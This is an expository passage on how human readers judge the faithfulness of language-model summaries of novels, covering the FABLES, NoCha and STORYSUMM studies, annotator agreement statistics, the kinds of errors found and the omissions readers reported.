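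The partial support label covers two situations. In one, a claim has a true half and a false half. For example, one claim from GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of *Divine Rivals* was that Iris's brother Forest is torn between protecting her and confronting his past actions. The reader labelled it unfaithful because Forest makes no real effort to confront his past and is mainly motivated by protecting Iris. Another reader could have given the same explanation and chosen partial support. Splitting the claim in two would have left less room for this disagreement.

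In the other situation, the claim is ambiguous and splitting it doesn't help. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a story about a strange figure and a summary that calls the event an alien abduction. Some people find this a reasonable reading, and others object that the story never mentions aliens. When three annotators judged machine-written summaries, all three agreed on only 73% of the claims. Agreement was not significantly higher for summaries written by people (76%), so the problem is not limited to machine-written ones. Having a model rewrite unclear claims to match the wording of the story raised agreement by 21 percentage points. Rewriting is therefore a good way to find out why readers disagree, but the original claim has to keep its own label so that the study doesn't score the corrected summary instead.

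Ding and colleagues use more precise labels. If a sentence can be read in two ways, annotators record a label for each. They use a separate label for sentences that the document supports only when combined with outside knowledge. In their example, an article mentions a golfer's green jackets and a summary mentions his Masters victories, which golf fans know are the same thing. On average, about 9% of the sentences got this label. A study of novels could borrow both labels and reserve "partial support" for claims that are right in one detail and wrong in another. The extra labels take more training, and readers who are not researchers may find them hard to tell apart.

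### Whether to demand evidence

Readers quoted the book for 3,051 of the 3,158 claims and could find nothing to cite for the other 107. Quotations are much harder to find for themes and style than for events. One reader thought the only accurate citation for themes and style would be the whole book, and another felt they could use 20 or 30 quotations for some of the broader claims.

False claims cause a different difficulty because readers can't always quote a passage to refute them. A reader can refute the claim that Roman's father pressures him by quoting the passage about the bribes, but the book has no passage to quote against an invented scene, such as Patricia's confrontation with June in *Yellowface*.

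Finding evidence also takes time. Ding and colleagues observed that it was the slowest part of the job even with short documents, and built a tool that highlights the relevant passages. Krishna and colleagues had tested automatic highlights on stories of about 5,000 words and found little benefit. Annotators looking for planted errors were 93% accurate without highlights and 92% with them, and their median time per clause was 41 seconds without highlights and 48 with them. Most annotators also used keyword search, especially when a claim was wrong and they had to rule out the whole story. Highlights seem unlikely to work better on a novel twenty times as long.

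In *STORYSUMM*, annotators had to give a written reason only when they labelled a sentence unfaithful. This saves work, but it makes "faithful" the quickest answer, which is a risk when readers receive a flat fee. Kim and colleagues asked for evidence for every label, so that accepting a claim also took some effort. A less demanding version would require a short reason for every label, and a quotation only when the claim is about a specific event. If that event never happens in the book, the reader could list the words they searched for and the chapters they checked.

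## How far one reader's labels can be trusted

Almost every label in *FABLES* is one person's judgment, because it is hard to find a second person who has read such a new book. Jamie Applegate Hunter's *Viciously Yours*, for example, came out on 23 January 2024, and the five models summarized it the following month. Kim and colleagues found a second reader for only two of their 26 books.

### Two checks on the readers

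For those two books, the second reader labelled 115 claims that already had a label, less than 4% of the collection. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of these claims and disagreed on 10. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.621.

Kappa is so much lower than the raw agreement because most claims are true. Two people who accepted nearly everything without thinking would still agree most of the time. The formula is

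κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Solving for p_e gives (0.913 − 0.621) / (1 − 0.621), or about 0.77. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 89 matching labels out of 115. That leaves 26 claims on which the readers could have done better than chance, and they did so on about 16.

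If every label other than "faithful" counts as a rejection, the published agreement and kappa fit a split of about 95 claims that both readers accepted, 10 that both rejected, and 10 that only one rejected. Both readers therefore rejected only about half of the 20 or so claims that at least one of them rejected. These counts are a reconstruction, since Kim and colleagues do not break the disagreements down by label. If some of the disagreements were between "unfaithful" and "partial support," the readers agreed on a larger share of the rejections.

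The readers therefore agreed well on true claims but much less on errors, which the study was meant to find. Their disagreement matters little for Claude 3 Opus's lead, because its share of faithful claims was almost 13 points above the next model's. But it makes the half-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo far too small to be reliable.

The other check tested whether readers were consistent with themselves. Each reader judged five summaries of a book. For five books picked at random, Kim and colleagues compared the reader's labels for the first and last summaries. Of the 127 claims in the first summaries, 46 had a counterpart with the same meaning in the last. For example, one summary of *Wildfire* claimed that Aurora is troubled by her father's disinterest and her parents' failed marriage, and another claimed that she struggles with her father's lack of attention and affection. The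 labels matched in all 46 cases, although the readers had judged three other summaries in between.

This is good evidence that readers did not label at random, but weaker evidence that the labels are right, because a reader who misremembers a scene will probably misremember it both times. The 46 claims may also be easier than average, since two models are more likely to report the same real event than to invent the same false one. With only 46 claims, all the labels would still match about once in 17 tries if readers contradicted themselves on 6% of such claims.

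### Why readers agreed more in NoCha

Karpinska and colleagues, whose readers wrote true and false claims instead of judging summaries, got much higher agreement. They hired one new reader for each of six books, and 148 of these readers' 152 labels (97.4%) matched the originals. Their appendix says the check covered 128 claims and gives human accuracy as 96.9%, which would be 124 out of 128. But it also counts 76 pairs, which makes 152 claims, so the 128 may come from an earlier stage of the work. Either way, four labels didn't match, and they came from the pair about the length of an engagement and the pair in which a reader had confused *The Great Gatsby* with a film.

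Part of the difference in kappa comes from chance agreement, which is about 50% in NoCha because half of its claims are false by design. If the readers in *FABLES* had agreed on 91.3% of an evenly balanced set, their kappa would have been about 0.83 instead of 0.62.

The rest probably comes from how the claims were written and checked. Karpinska and colleagues told their writers that each true claim had to be "indisputably true" and each false one "indisputably false as a whole." Two of the authors checked every claim at least three times and went back to the writer if anything seemed unclear or subjective. The second readers were also well prepared. All but one had already written claims about other books for the project. The other was a volunteer who read the book for this task and labelled the claims right after finishing it.

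Researchers who judge summaries cannot filter claims this way. If a model writes that a novel "delves into themes of love, loyalty, and the harrowing choices" of wartime, someone has to label that claim or leave it out of the score. Removing every vague claim would raise agreement, but it would hide one of the faults readers complained about most in weaker models' summaries. The 97% in NoCha is best read as what people can achieve on clear questions about a book they know, and 91% as closer to what to expect when they label claims from real summaries.

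### Errors that everyone missed

Agreement between two readers also doesn't reveal errors that both missed. Finding those errors requires labeling the same summaries in several different ways, which is practical only with short texts. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah and colleagues did this with 32 amateur stories from two Reddit forums, most of them less than a page long. Three models from the GPT and Claude families summarized each story, giving 96 summaries averaging 139 words.

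The choice of annotators made a large difference. Four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and four from Upwork gave each summary a single label, and a summary counted as faithful for a group if at least three of its four workers accepted it. The Mechanical Turk workers accepted 97% of the summaries and the Upwork workers 64%. The researchers themselves accepted 45%, although a later table gives 55% for their final labels. Subbiah and colleagues advise against using Mechanical Turk for this work. Kim and colleagues hired on Upwork, the better of the two, but even there the annotators were more lenient than the researchers.

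Subbiah and colleagues then compared three ways of labelling:

- Three Upwork annotators who had passed a trial exercise labelled every sentence and explained each rejection. A summary was unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- Three of the authors, acting as experts, labelled each summary as a whole and discussed their differences until they agreed. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries.
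- In a hybrid method, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary. Three other Upwork workers read the list, wrote why they accepted or rejected each suggestion, and then labelled the whole summary.

For the final labels, Subbiah and colleagues accepted every error that the annotators or the experts reported. They checked the hybrid method's reported errors by hand and discarded the mistaken ones. In the final set, 60 summaries are labeled unfaithful and 36 faithful. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more people and corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does.

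| | Annotators | Experts | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa within the group | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | 35 | 43 | 50 |
| Found by this method alone | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Faithful summaries wrongly rejected, out of 36 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The annotators and experts have zeros by construction, because the final set includes everything they reported. In the first row, the annotators missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, even though they agreed with one another almost perfectly. Subbiah and colleagues report that the annotators found two thirds of the errors, slightly more than the 58% these counts imply. The experts missed 17 of the unfaithful summaries, 11 of which the annotators had caught.

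All three methods caught mistakes about the main events. The errors that only one method caught were usually small. In one story, a girl tells a stray terrier "I'll see you tomorrow," and the dog takes this to be his name. A summary called him "a small terrier named Tomorrow," and only the experts objected. In another, a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her, but the summary said the same man did both. Only the hybrid method caught this error.

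The hybrid method's mistakes show that suggesting errors to annotators can mislead them. In one story, a woman named Margaret Scott curses a man, and his daughter Hope suffers for it. GPT-4 flagged the summary's description of Hope as a victim of the curse as an error, and the annotators agreed because the curse was aimed at her father. But Hope says in the story that the woman "cursed me to this life."

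These results can't be used to calculate a correction for novels. The annotators in *STORYSUMM* were new to the stories, some of which were confusingly written, while the readers in *FABLES* had chosen their books and had to look for evidence for every label. The counts above are also for whole summaries, and one bad sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Still, a reader relying on memory of a 120,000-token book has more chances to miss a small error than someone with a one-page story on the screen. The shares of faithful claims in *FABLES* are therefore probably somewhat too high, and the missed errors are likely to be small.

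### Claims with no single right label

Two readers can sometimes disagree without either being wrong. The title *Is the Top Still Spinning?* refers to the film *Inception*, in which the hero spins a top to find out whether he is dreaming. The film ends before the audience can see whether the top falls. If a summary claims that the top is about to fall, one viewer can reasonably accept this and another reject it.

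In that study, Subbiah and colleagues went back to the 96 summaries from *STORYSUMM* and classified each claim as objective or subjective, treating every sentence as a claim. Most of the claims that people had labelled unfaithful were also subjective. The two authors who did the classification found four sources of ambiguity:

- The summary uses a word whose meaning only partly overlaps with the story's wording. This was the most common type.
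- It assumes a minor detail that the story doesn't state.
- It skips a step in the chain of causes, which some people accept as a fair abbreviation.
- It states outright what the author left open, as in the example from *Inception*. This was the least common type.

To test whether these features cause disagreement, Subbiah and colleagues had a model rewrite claims to add or remove them. All three annotators agreed on 27% of the claims written to be subjective and 56% of those written to be objective. Ambiguity clearly matters, but 56% is still low, and the researchers attribute many of the remaining disagreements to annotators' mistakes. When a second reader disagrees, the cause could therefore be ambiguity or a mistake, and the label alone doesn't show which.

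Rewriting unclear claims raised agreement from 36% to 57%, but clearer wording probably accounts for only part of that gain, because the rewriting also corrected errors. A majority of annotators judged 89% of the rewritten claims faithful, compared with 20% of the originals, and people agree more easily about claims that are plainly true.

The *FABLES* labels most exposed to this problem are the 417 for partial support and the 71 for claims that readers could not verify. Kim and colleagues left both groups out of their later tests of automatic raters because they considered these labels more subjective.

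The stricter labels that Ding and colleagues use remove part of the ambiguity. They have a label for sentences that need outside knowledge, and a separate one for fabrication. A sentence is fabricated if the document does not contradict it but does not support it either, even with outside knowledge. The claim that *Wildfire* is the first book in its series would count as fabricated under these rules. The reader in *FABLES* who rejected it would have reached the same verdict, but with a stated reason for using knowledge from outside the book.

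Their definitions assume that the document and outside knowledge never contradict each other. That assumption is reasonable for the news articles and similar short texts they used, but it fails for a novel in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo. A study of fiction would also need a rule that the book always takes priority.

Ding and colleagues also checked their labels differently, by having a second annotator review each of the first annotator's labels. The annotators then rechecked any clear-cut label that conflicted with the output of one of five language models. This is a good way to correct slips, but it doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently, because a reviewer who sees the first label may be inclined to accept it.

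Readers may also let a mistake pass if most of the summary is right, as annotators apparently did in *Averaging Bias*. Labelling claims one at a time limits this, because the reader has to judge a bad claim even if the other 23 are good. But a reader may still accept a claim that has three correct details and one wrong one.

### Why 3,158 claims are not 3,158 observations

*FABLES* also contains less evidence than its size suggests. Each book has about 121 claims, and a single reader labelled all or nearly all of them. If that reader is strict, or has forgotten the middle of the book, many of the labels will be affected in the same way. A confusing plot makes errors more likely in all five summaries, and the summaries repeat one another. In the consistency check, 36% of the claims in the first summary had an equivalent in the last, so the reader was often judging the same claim again.

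Survey statisticians deal with this using the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two observations from the same group. If ρ is 0, the claims are independent and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, all the claims about a book get the same label, and 121 claims provide no more information than one.

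Suppose ρ is 0.05, a weak correlation. With 121 claims per book, the design effect is 1 + 120 × 0.05 = 7. Dividing 3,158 by 7 gives about 450 effective claims. Readers labelled 76.7% of the claims faithful. The margin of error on that figure would be about 1.5 percentage points if the claims were independent, but about 4 points with 450 effective claims.

The effective number of claims depends heavily on ρ. It would be more than 1,400 if ρ were 0.01, but only about 240 if ρ were 0.1. Anyone could estimate ρ from the published labels. Grouping by book may also overstate the effective number, because 14 readers covered the 26 books and each reader's habits carry over from book to book. Grouping the claims by reader instead gives 14 groups of about 226 claims, and with the same ρ of 0.05 the effective number falls to roughly 260.

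Relying on one reader affects comparisons between models less, because the same reader judged all five summaries of a book. For example, a lenient reader might accept 95% of Claude's claims about one novel and 85% of GPT-4's, while a strict reader of another novel accepts 80% and 70%. Claude's score differs by 15 points between the two books, but its lead is 10 points both times because the second reader's strictness lowers both models' scores by the same amount.

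Differences in how well each model handles a particular kind of book do not cancel out. A researcher can account for them by calculating the difference between two models on each of the 26 books and checking how much those differences vary. This is a fairer test than comparing two percentages, each based on hundreds of claims.

### What an outsider can check

If a second reader is unavailable, the next best check would be for someone who hasn't read the book to review the first reader's labels using the written reasons and quotations. Kim and colleagues tried something like this when they analysed the rejected claims, and found that the reasons and quotations often weren't good enough to check the labels.

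The researchers analysed 247 claims labelled "unfaithful", one fewer than in their table of labels. They set aside 42 (17%) as too unclear to classify without more explanation from the reader. They then checked whether the quotations covered every part of the reader's reasoning. The quotations did so in 51.6% of cases according to the appendix text, but in 56.1% according to the accompanying table, which lists another 34.7% as partly covered, 1.5% as backed by irrelevant quotations and 7.7% as having no quotation. On either figure, almost half of the rejections depend at least partly on the reader's word.

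In most of the incomplete cases, the reader had looked for a relevant passage and found none. In 19.4% of the rejections, the reader rejected the claim because the book doesn't support it, not because anything in the book contradicts it. An outsider can check an objection such as "Patricia never confronts June" only by reading *Yellowface*.

Even a complete set of quotations may not be enough to verify a label. Claims name their characters, but novels mostly use pronouns. A passage in which "he" bribes someone to get "him" a job supports a claim about Roman Kitt and his father only if the reader quotes enough of the chapter to identify them. Kim and colleagues conclude that asking readers for self-contained evidence for every claim would make the task much harder and sometimes impossible.

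A smaller improvement would be to ask readers to add names in brackets to their quotations and cite the chapter. An outsider with a copy of the book could then check claims about specific events. A second person who has read the book would still have to check claims about themes, motives and scenes that aren't in it.

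## The errors that readers of the whole book found

Kim and colleagues used the readers' written reasons to sort the false claims by subject and by how a reader could tell they were false. They set aside 42 unclear cases, which left 205 unfaithful claims. They did not sort the 417 claims with partial support, so the results cover only the clearest errors, a little over a quarter of the claims that readers did not call faithful. They also do not report how often two people would have sorted a claim the same way.

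### What the false claims were about

A claim could get several labels, since it might contain several statements. The shares in the third column add up to 100%, so they are shares of the more than 300 labels, not of the 205 claims. The last two columns show, for each subject, how often a reader could reject the claim from one fact in the book and how often it took more. The remaining labels went to subjective judgments and claims that depend on outside knowledge.

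| Subject | What it covers | Share of labels (%) | Rejected from one fact (%) | Took more than one step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Relationships, character traits, the condition of a person or place | 38.6 | 39.4 | 48.8 |
| Event | Something that a person does or that happens to them | 31.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Cause or effect | Motives, goals, reasons, consequences | 11.2 | 30.6 | 61.1 |
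| High-level | Themes, setting, the way the story unfolds | 11.2 | 16.7 | 55.6 |
| Introspection | Thoughts, feelings, opinions | 7.5 | 42.3 | 50.0 |

Some errors about states are hard to catch by searching the book. In one summary of *Viciously Yours*, the magic of the royal fae appears after twenty-five years. The reader explained that the fae are born with magic, which reaches full strength at twenty-five. Someone who searched for "twenty-five" would probably find a passage linking that age to magic and accept the claim. Others are easy to catch this way. In one summary of Tess Gerritsen's *The Spy Coast*, Phillip Hardwicke, a businessman whom everyone thinks dead, turns out to be alive. The survivor is actually Bella Hardwicke, and a search for the surname would probably turn up the scene.

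An error in a summary is easier to check when the event happened and only a detail is wrong. In one summary of *The Guest*, Alex attends a gathering at Victor's house, but in the novel it is at Helen's, which anyone can confirm by finding the scene. Invented scenes, such as Patricia's confrontation with June in *Yellowface*, are much harder to check by searching.

Errors about causes often join true facts with a false connection. In one summary of a murder mystery, Alan Bushy, the abusive ex-boyfriend of a character named Lilly, becomes a suspect because the murders are so meticulous. The reader pointed out that he becomes a suspect because he abused Lilly. Searching the book for his name would confirm that he is a suspect but would not show that the summary has the reason wrong. In a summary of Trang Thanh Tran's *She Is a Haunting*, Jade becomes curious about a house because she discovers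 a love story, but the reader traced her curiosity to a dream.

A summary can give a character a feeling that appears nowhere in the book. One summary of *Yellowface* had June meet Athena at a literary event and feel admiration, intimidation and self-doubt. The reader objected that the book never shows June admiring Athena. Confirming this requires knowing every scene in which June thinks about Athena, and those scenes make up a large part of the novel. Another reader might see admiration in June's envy, so this label is less certain than the one about Helen's house.

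One of the high-level errors is a claim that the story in Curtis Sittenfeld's *Romantic Comedy* is non-linear and "switches between alternate worlds or viewpoints." The book's reader called the narrative largely linear. A claim about another novel has nearly the same wording, though its reader described that book as linear and almost exclusively from one character's point of view. The phrase probably came from the prompts, which Chang and colleagues had published with their study of coherence and Kim and colleagues reused. A person who had read neither book could become suspicious just by seeing the two claims side by side.

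### How much of the book it takes to reject a claim

Across all subjects, Kim and colleagues classified 50.2% of the rejections as indirect and 36.8% as direct. They classified 7.2% as subjective, such as the objection that Forest makes no real effort to confront his past in *Divine Rivals*, and 5.7% as needing outside information, such as the order of the books in the series that includes *Wildfire*. These percentages are consistent with a total of 209 labels, so nearly every claim received only one label.

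A direct rejection takes one step. One summary said that Maggie, the main character of *The Spy Coast*, has a brief affair with a doctor named Danny, but the book states that they are married. An indirect rejection takes more steps. One claim about *The Guest* said that Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences. The reader answered that they have none, since Jack comes from a wealthy, privileged home and Alex does not live that kind of life, although the novel gives little of her background. Someone who searched only for scenes with both characters might not find the facts that contradict the claim.

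Rejections also counted as indirect when the reader argued that nothing in the book supports the claim. One summary called Maggie a skilled assassin as well as a former intelligence officer, and the reader found no evidence of this. To reject such a claim, a person has to know that no part of the book supports it.

A rejection can be indirect because it combines two facts from the same page, so the 50.2% is not the share of errors that require whole-book reasoning, in which a person has to combine information spread over the book. The clearest cases of whole-book reasoning are the rejections for lack of support, which make up 19.4% of the total in one of the paper's tables. The breakdown by model implies a higher overall share, about 26%. In that breakdown, the share is between 23.1% and 40.8% for every model except Claude 3 Opus, which had none but also had only 12 errors in this analysis,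 too few to pull the average down to 19.4%.

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest share of unsupported claims, 40.8%, and the book directly contradicted only 24.5% of its errors. A single fact was enough to reject eight of Claude's 12 errors. If better models mostly make errors of that kind, searching the book would catch more of them, but 12 errors are too few to establish a pattern.

Karpinska and colleagues measured the amount of evidence more directly by asking four people who had written claims for NoCha to go back to two of their books each and decide how much text a person would need to label each claim correctly. The annotators labeled 121 claim pairs from eight books, choosing between one or two consecutive sentences, a passage of up to three or four paragraphs, and information scattered through the text. The instructions include an example of the first kind, the claim that Trey, Ace's son,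 welcomes Sonya to the manor, because Trey says all of this when he greets her.

A pair got the broader of the labels for its two claims, because a model has to label both correctly to get credit.

| Evidence needed | Claim pairs (%) | True claims (%) | False claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4 | 18.2 | 13.2 |
| A passage | 39.7 | 43.8 | 39.7 |
| Scattered through the book | 47.9 | 38.0 | 47.1 |

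False claims needed scattered evidence in 57 cases and true claims in 46. This supports the idea that rejecting a claim takes more knowledge than confirming one, but the difference is modest, and the two claims in a pair had the same label 87.6% of the time.

One of the true claims in the collection shows how evidence can be scattered. In Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child when she disappeared in 1966. The chapters set in 1966 leave open whether the father was John or Lord Gravesdown. Late in the book, John tells Annie, the daughter of Emily's baby Laura, that he is her grandfather. A search for Emily's pregnancy would lead to the 1966 chapters rather than to the conversation that identifies the father.

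Another claim, about a mystery set at a writers' festival on a train, is that all the writers skipped an excursion because they had to stay for an event. A passage about the excursion seems to confirm this, because it shows the other tourists leaving and chairs set out for the festival. But Juliet goes on the excursion, and she is an accomplished writer whom the festival had originally invited. A reader has to know who Juliet is to notice the error.

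Karpinska and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o could judge claims from search results alone. They used BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, to pick out excerpts averaging 285 words. Given the top five excerpts, GPT-4o labelled both claims correctly in 46.7% of the pairs that depend on one or two sentences and in 25.9% of those with scattered evidence. Guessing would give 25%. With 50 excerpts, on average 17% of the book, the figures rose to 73.3% and 41.4%. Only 15 pairs depended on one or two sentences, so 73.3% means 11 pairs. A person would also search better, by trying other words and reading around each result.

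The 47.9% figure does not apply to errors in real summaries. Karpinska and colleagues asked their writers for false claims that were hard to verify, so scattered evidence is probably more common in their collection than it is for those errors. Each label is also one person's opinion about a book they knew well. Someone who already knows that John is the grandfather may overlook an earlier hint that would have settled the question. The category for scattered evidence is broad, covering anything from two distant sentences to a theme that runs through every chapter.

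### Faults that no single claim contains

Kim and colleagues also went through the readers' 130 comments on whole summaries and recorded which problems each mentioned. The figures are percentages of each model's summaries.

| Problem | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any omission | 52.0 | 80.8 | 65.4 | 84.6 | 65.4 |
| Missing events | 33.3 | 57.7 | 38.5 | 65.4 | 38.5 |
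| Missing details | 16.7 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 38.5 |
| Missing characters | 4.2 | 23.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 23.1 |
| Missing relationships | 8.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 15.4 |
| Missing themes | 12.5 | 15.4 | 3.9 | 15.4 | 19.2 |
| Events in the wrong order | 33.3 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 61.5 |
| Too much weight on minor matters | 20.8 | 34.6 | 19.2 | 30.8 | 46.2 |
| Too little weight on major ones | 12.5 | 23.1 | 19.2 | 38.5 | 34.6 |
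| Vague or generic statements | 0.0 | 23.1 | 3.9 | 38.5 | 38.5 |

These figures probably understate the problems, because people don't mention everything in a general comment. Every summary by Claude had at least one claim that readers had judged not fully faithful, but only 58.3% of their comments on Claude's summaries raised factual errors. Some readers may also have noticed omissions without mentioning them.

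An omission can mislead someone even if every claim in the summary is true. In *Divine Rivals*, Iris exchanges letters with a stranger called Carver, who is really her rival, Roman. One reader complained that a summary left out this "huge plot point." GPT-4 Turbo's summary omits it, mentioning a mysterious figure named Carver whose letters comfort Iris and, separately, a colleague named Roman who falls in love with her. Someone who had read the book could accept both claims, but someone who knew only the summary would think Carver and Roman were different men. Annotators looking for confusing passages, as in the study by Chang and colleagues, might have asked who Carver is, but they could not have supplied the answer.

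Readers complained about missing events more often than about any other kind of omission. One reader of *The Guest* said the summary left out three episodes in which Alex attaches herself to strangers, as well as an early scene in which she almost drowns, and argued that these drive the story. A reader of *She Is a Haunting* said the summary left out the main antagonists altogether. Other complaints depended more on taste. One reader wanted a summary to mention water, pools and beaches as recurring metaphors, which another person might not expect from a page about a whole novel. Kim and colleagues did not give readers a list of events that a good summary should contain, so each reader used their own standard.

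A model's accuracy did not predict how often its summaries left things out. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same share of faithful claims, but readers reported omissions in 17 of GPT-4's 26 summaries and 21 of GPT-4 Turbo's. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims and the same omission rate as GPT-4. Length probably explains part of this, because GPT-4 and Mixtral wrote the summaries with the most claims and so had room for more events. But Claude had fewer claims per summary than either and the fewest complaints about omissions.

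Checking claims separately also doesn't reveal whether they are in the right order. One summary of *Romantic Comedy* correctly said that Sally and Noah marry but put the marriage too early, and the reader suggested moving it closer to the conclusion. Order can also affect a summary's meaning. In Claude's summary of *Divine Rivals*, Iris's brother rescues her during the attack on Avalon Bluff. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary, she reunites with him before she and Roman decide to stay in the town as the attack approaches. A person comparing the summaries could see that they conflict, but would need the novel to know which one to correct.

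Readers complained least about order in the summaries by Claude and GPT-4 Turbo, the two models that worked with the largest chunks. This is probably because a model that has most of the book in one prompt has fewer partial summaries to fit together. But readers did not always object to a new order. Emilia Hart's *Weyward* alternates between three stories, and GPT-4 Turbo's summary told them one after another. Its reader noted the difference but still called the summary good.

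Of all the faults, claim-by-claim scoring handles vagueness worst, because vagueness can raise the score. One reader thought that most of the claims in a GPT-4 summary were true, but that it skipped plot points in favour of broad statements about themes, and that someone who had not read the book would not understand it. Another reader found that many of GPT-4 Turbo's claims about *Romantic Comedy* were paraphrases of one another about overcoming challenges and insecurities. A model that makes one true statement in five different ways gets credit for five faithful claims.

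### Endings, acknowledgements and author biographies

Claude and GPT-4 Turbo, which often received the entire novel in one prompt, tended to give too much space to its ending. Kim and colleagues report this for at least 20% of Claude's summaries (about five) and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's (about two). One reader of *Divine Rivals* noticed that, of the summaries read so far, only Claude's included claims about the last chapter, which the novel tells from the god Dacre's point of view. Three of that summary's 22 claims are about the chapter. Kim and colleagues suspect that the models have difficulty processing long inputs.

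*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models. It compares Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 public-domain novels, from *Emma* to *The Maltese Falcon*, with summaries by nine models. Each model summarized each book four times, twice from the full text and twice from only the title and author. In each pair, one summary was written with Wikipedia's advice on plot summaries and one without it.

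Hicke and colleagues matched each summary sentence to the chapters containing the events it describes, to find out which parts of a novel a summary covers. Two experts did this by hand for four novels, and then a language model did it for the whole collection. The model's F1 score against the experts was 80 out of 100, so a fair number of its matches are wrong. But it matched the sentences from Wikipedia in the same way, so the comparison between human-written and model-written summaries is more reliable than any single match.

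They then calculated the average position of the matched chapters, from 0 at the beginning of the novel to 1 at the end. It was 0.54 for Wikipedia and 0.57 for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of about one chapter, since the novels average 32 chapters. Summaries by Llama 4 Scout (0.49) and GLM 4 (0.51) put less weight on the later chapters than Wikipedia's did. The average doesn't show that coverage in GPT 5.4's summaries jumps near the end of the book.

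Summaries emphasized the end of the book more when models had the full text (0.57) than when they had only the title (0.53), so memorized summaries do not fully explain this emphasis. Summaries written from the full text also skipped fewer chapters, with no sentence for 27% of them, compared with 42% for summaries written from the title alone.

By this measure, some recent models cover about as much of a novel as people do. Wikipedia's summaries skipped 22% of the chapters. Averaged over all four prompts, GPT 5.4's skipped 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's skipped 24%. These results are encouraging compared with the omissions that readers reported in 2024, but chapter coverage measures something different. A summary can rightly skip a chapter in which little happens, and it can mention a chapter while leaving out its most important event.

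People who write summaries also depart from chapter order. Hicke and colleagues scored how closely the order of each summary's sentences follows the novel, with 1 for perfect order. Wikipedia's summaries averaged 0.70, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.73. A summary can therefore depart from chapter order without being wrong, and someone who knows the story has to decide whether the change misleads.

To look for a cause, Hicke and colleagues examined one small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, while it summarized four novels. They measured its attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the chapter with the most weight was one that the summary sentence described in 86% to 95% of cases. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, this was true in only 25% to 33% of cases. The model seems to have more trouble finding the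 right chapter in a longer book. This could explain poor coverage, but it doesn't explain why the ending would get more space.

No reader judged whether these summaries gave the ending too much weight. Hicke and colleagues used Wikipedia as the standard, and its editors also slightly favor the later chapters, perhaps because plots are resolved there. The complaints in *FABLES* are better evidence that the emphasis can bother a reader, but there were only a handful, and they concerned models that developers have since replaced. A difference of one chapter on average may be too small for most readers to notice.

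The pages after the ending caused worse mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that text from outside the story had influenced 19.2% of GPT-4's summaries, 19.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, 23.1% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 34.6% of Mixtral's, but none of Claude's. One of the researchers judged this, because readers could see that a claim was wrong or out of place but didn't always know where it came from.

The most extreme case is GPT-4 Turbo's summary of Carissa Broadbent's *Six Scorched Roses*, a fantasy with characters named Lilith and Vale. The summary adds a parallel plot about modern city-dwellers who are not in the novel: Alex, an Instagram influencer; Jordan, who makes TikTok videos; Sam, an activist on Twitter; and Taylor, who uses Facebook for business and family. The model apparently made them up from the mention of the author's social media accounts.

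Checking claims one at a time catches invented characters like these but misses accurate material that doesn't belong in the summary. GPT-4's summary of Kate Goldbeck's *You, Again* discusses a subplot that Goldbeck cut from the novel, in which a character works as a comedian on a cruise ship. The subplot comes from an interview printed at the end of the book. The reader found the summary largely factual but complained that it spent too much space on the interview.

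A summary can also replace names in the story with names from these pages. One reader wrote that a set of claims was accurate except that the summary called Charlie "Clair", who is not in the book. Removing the acknowledgements, interviews and author biographies before summarizing would prevent most of these mistakes.

### What someone could catch without having read the book

People who had not read the book could also find these errors. The invented influencers are probably the easiest to catch, since a search for "Instagram" would lead to the author's biography. Anyone with the text could also check that the gathering is at Helen's house, and booksellers' websites show where *Wildfire* falls in its series.

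People who haven't read a book can also find some omissions by comparing its summaries. Claude's and GPT-4's summaries of *Divine Rivals* both reveal that Iris is writing to Roman, so a person who read all five summaries would notice that GPT-4 Turbo's leaves this out. Comparison doesn't help when every summary omits the same thing. For example, one reader of a Tessa Bailey romance complained that all the summaries ignored the importance of the hero's family.

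A search may be more reliable than a reader's memory for small details. Someone who hadn't read the book would have had to look up how long the couple in NoCha had been engaged, and might have found the one mention that the second reader had forgotten.

The share of errors that non-readers would catch could be lower or higher than the 36.8% share of direct rejections. The reader already knew which fact contradicted the claim and where to look for it. A searcher has only the words of the claim, and the passage that refutes it may use pronouns or describe the event in other terms. But a patient searcher could work out some of the indirect cases.

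The advantage of having read the book is an inference, because neither Kim and colleagues nor Karpinska and colleagues gave the same claims to both readers and non-readers. Chang and colleagues had annotators work without the book, but those annotators judged different novels and looked for different faults, so their results can't serve as the comparison.

A direct test would need four groups judging the same claims about the same books: readers with the searchable text, readers without it, non-readers with it and non-readers without it. Non-readers without the text would show how many false claims people can spot because they sound wrong. Comparing the two groups of readers would show how much they depend on looking things up. The most important comparison is between readers and non-readers who have the text and the same amount of time.

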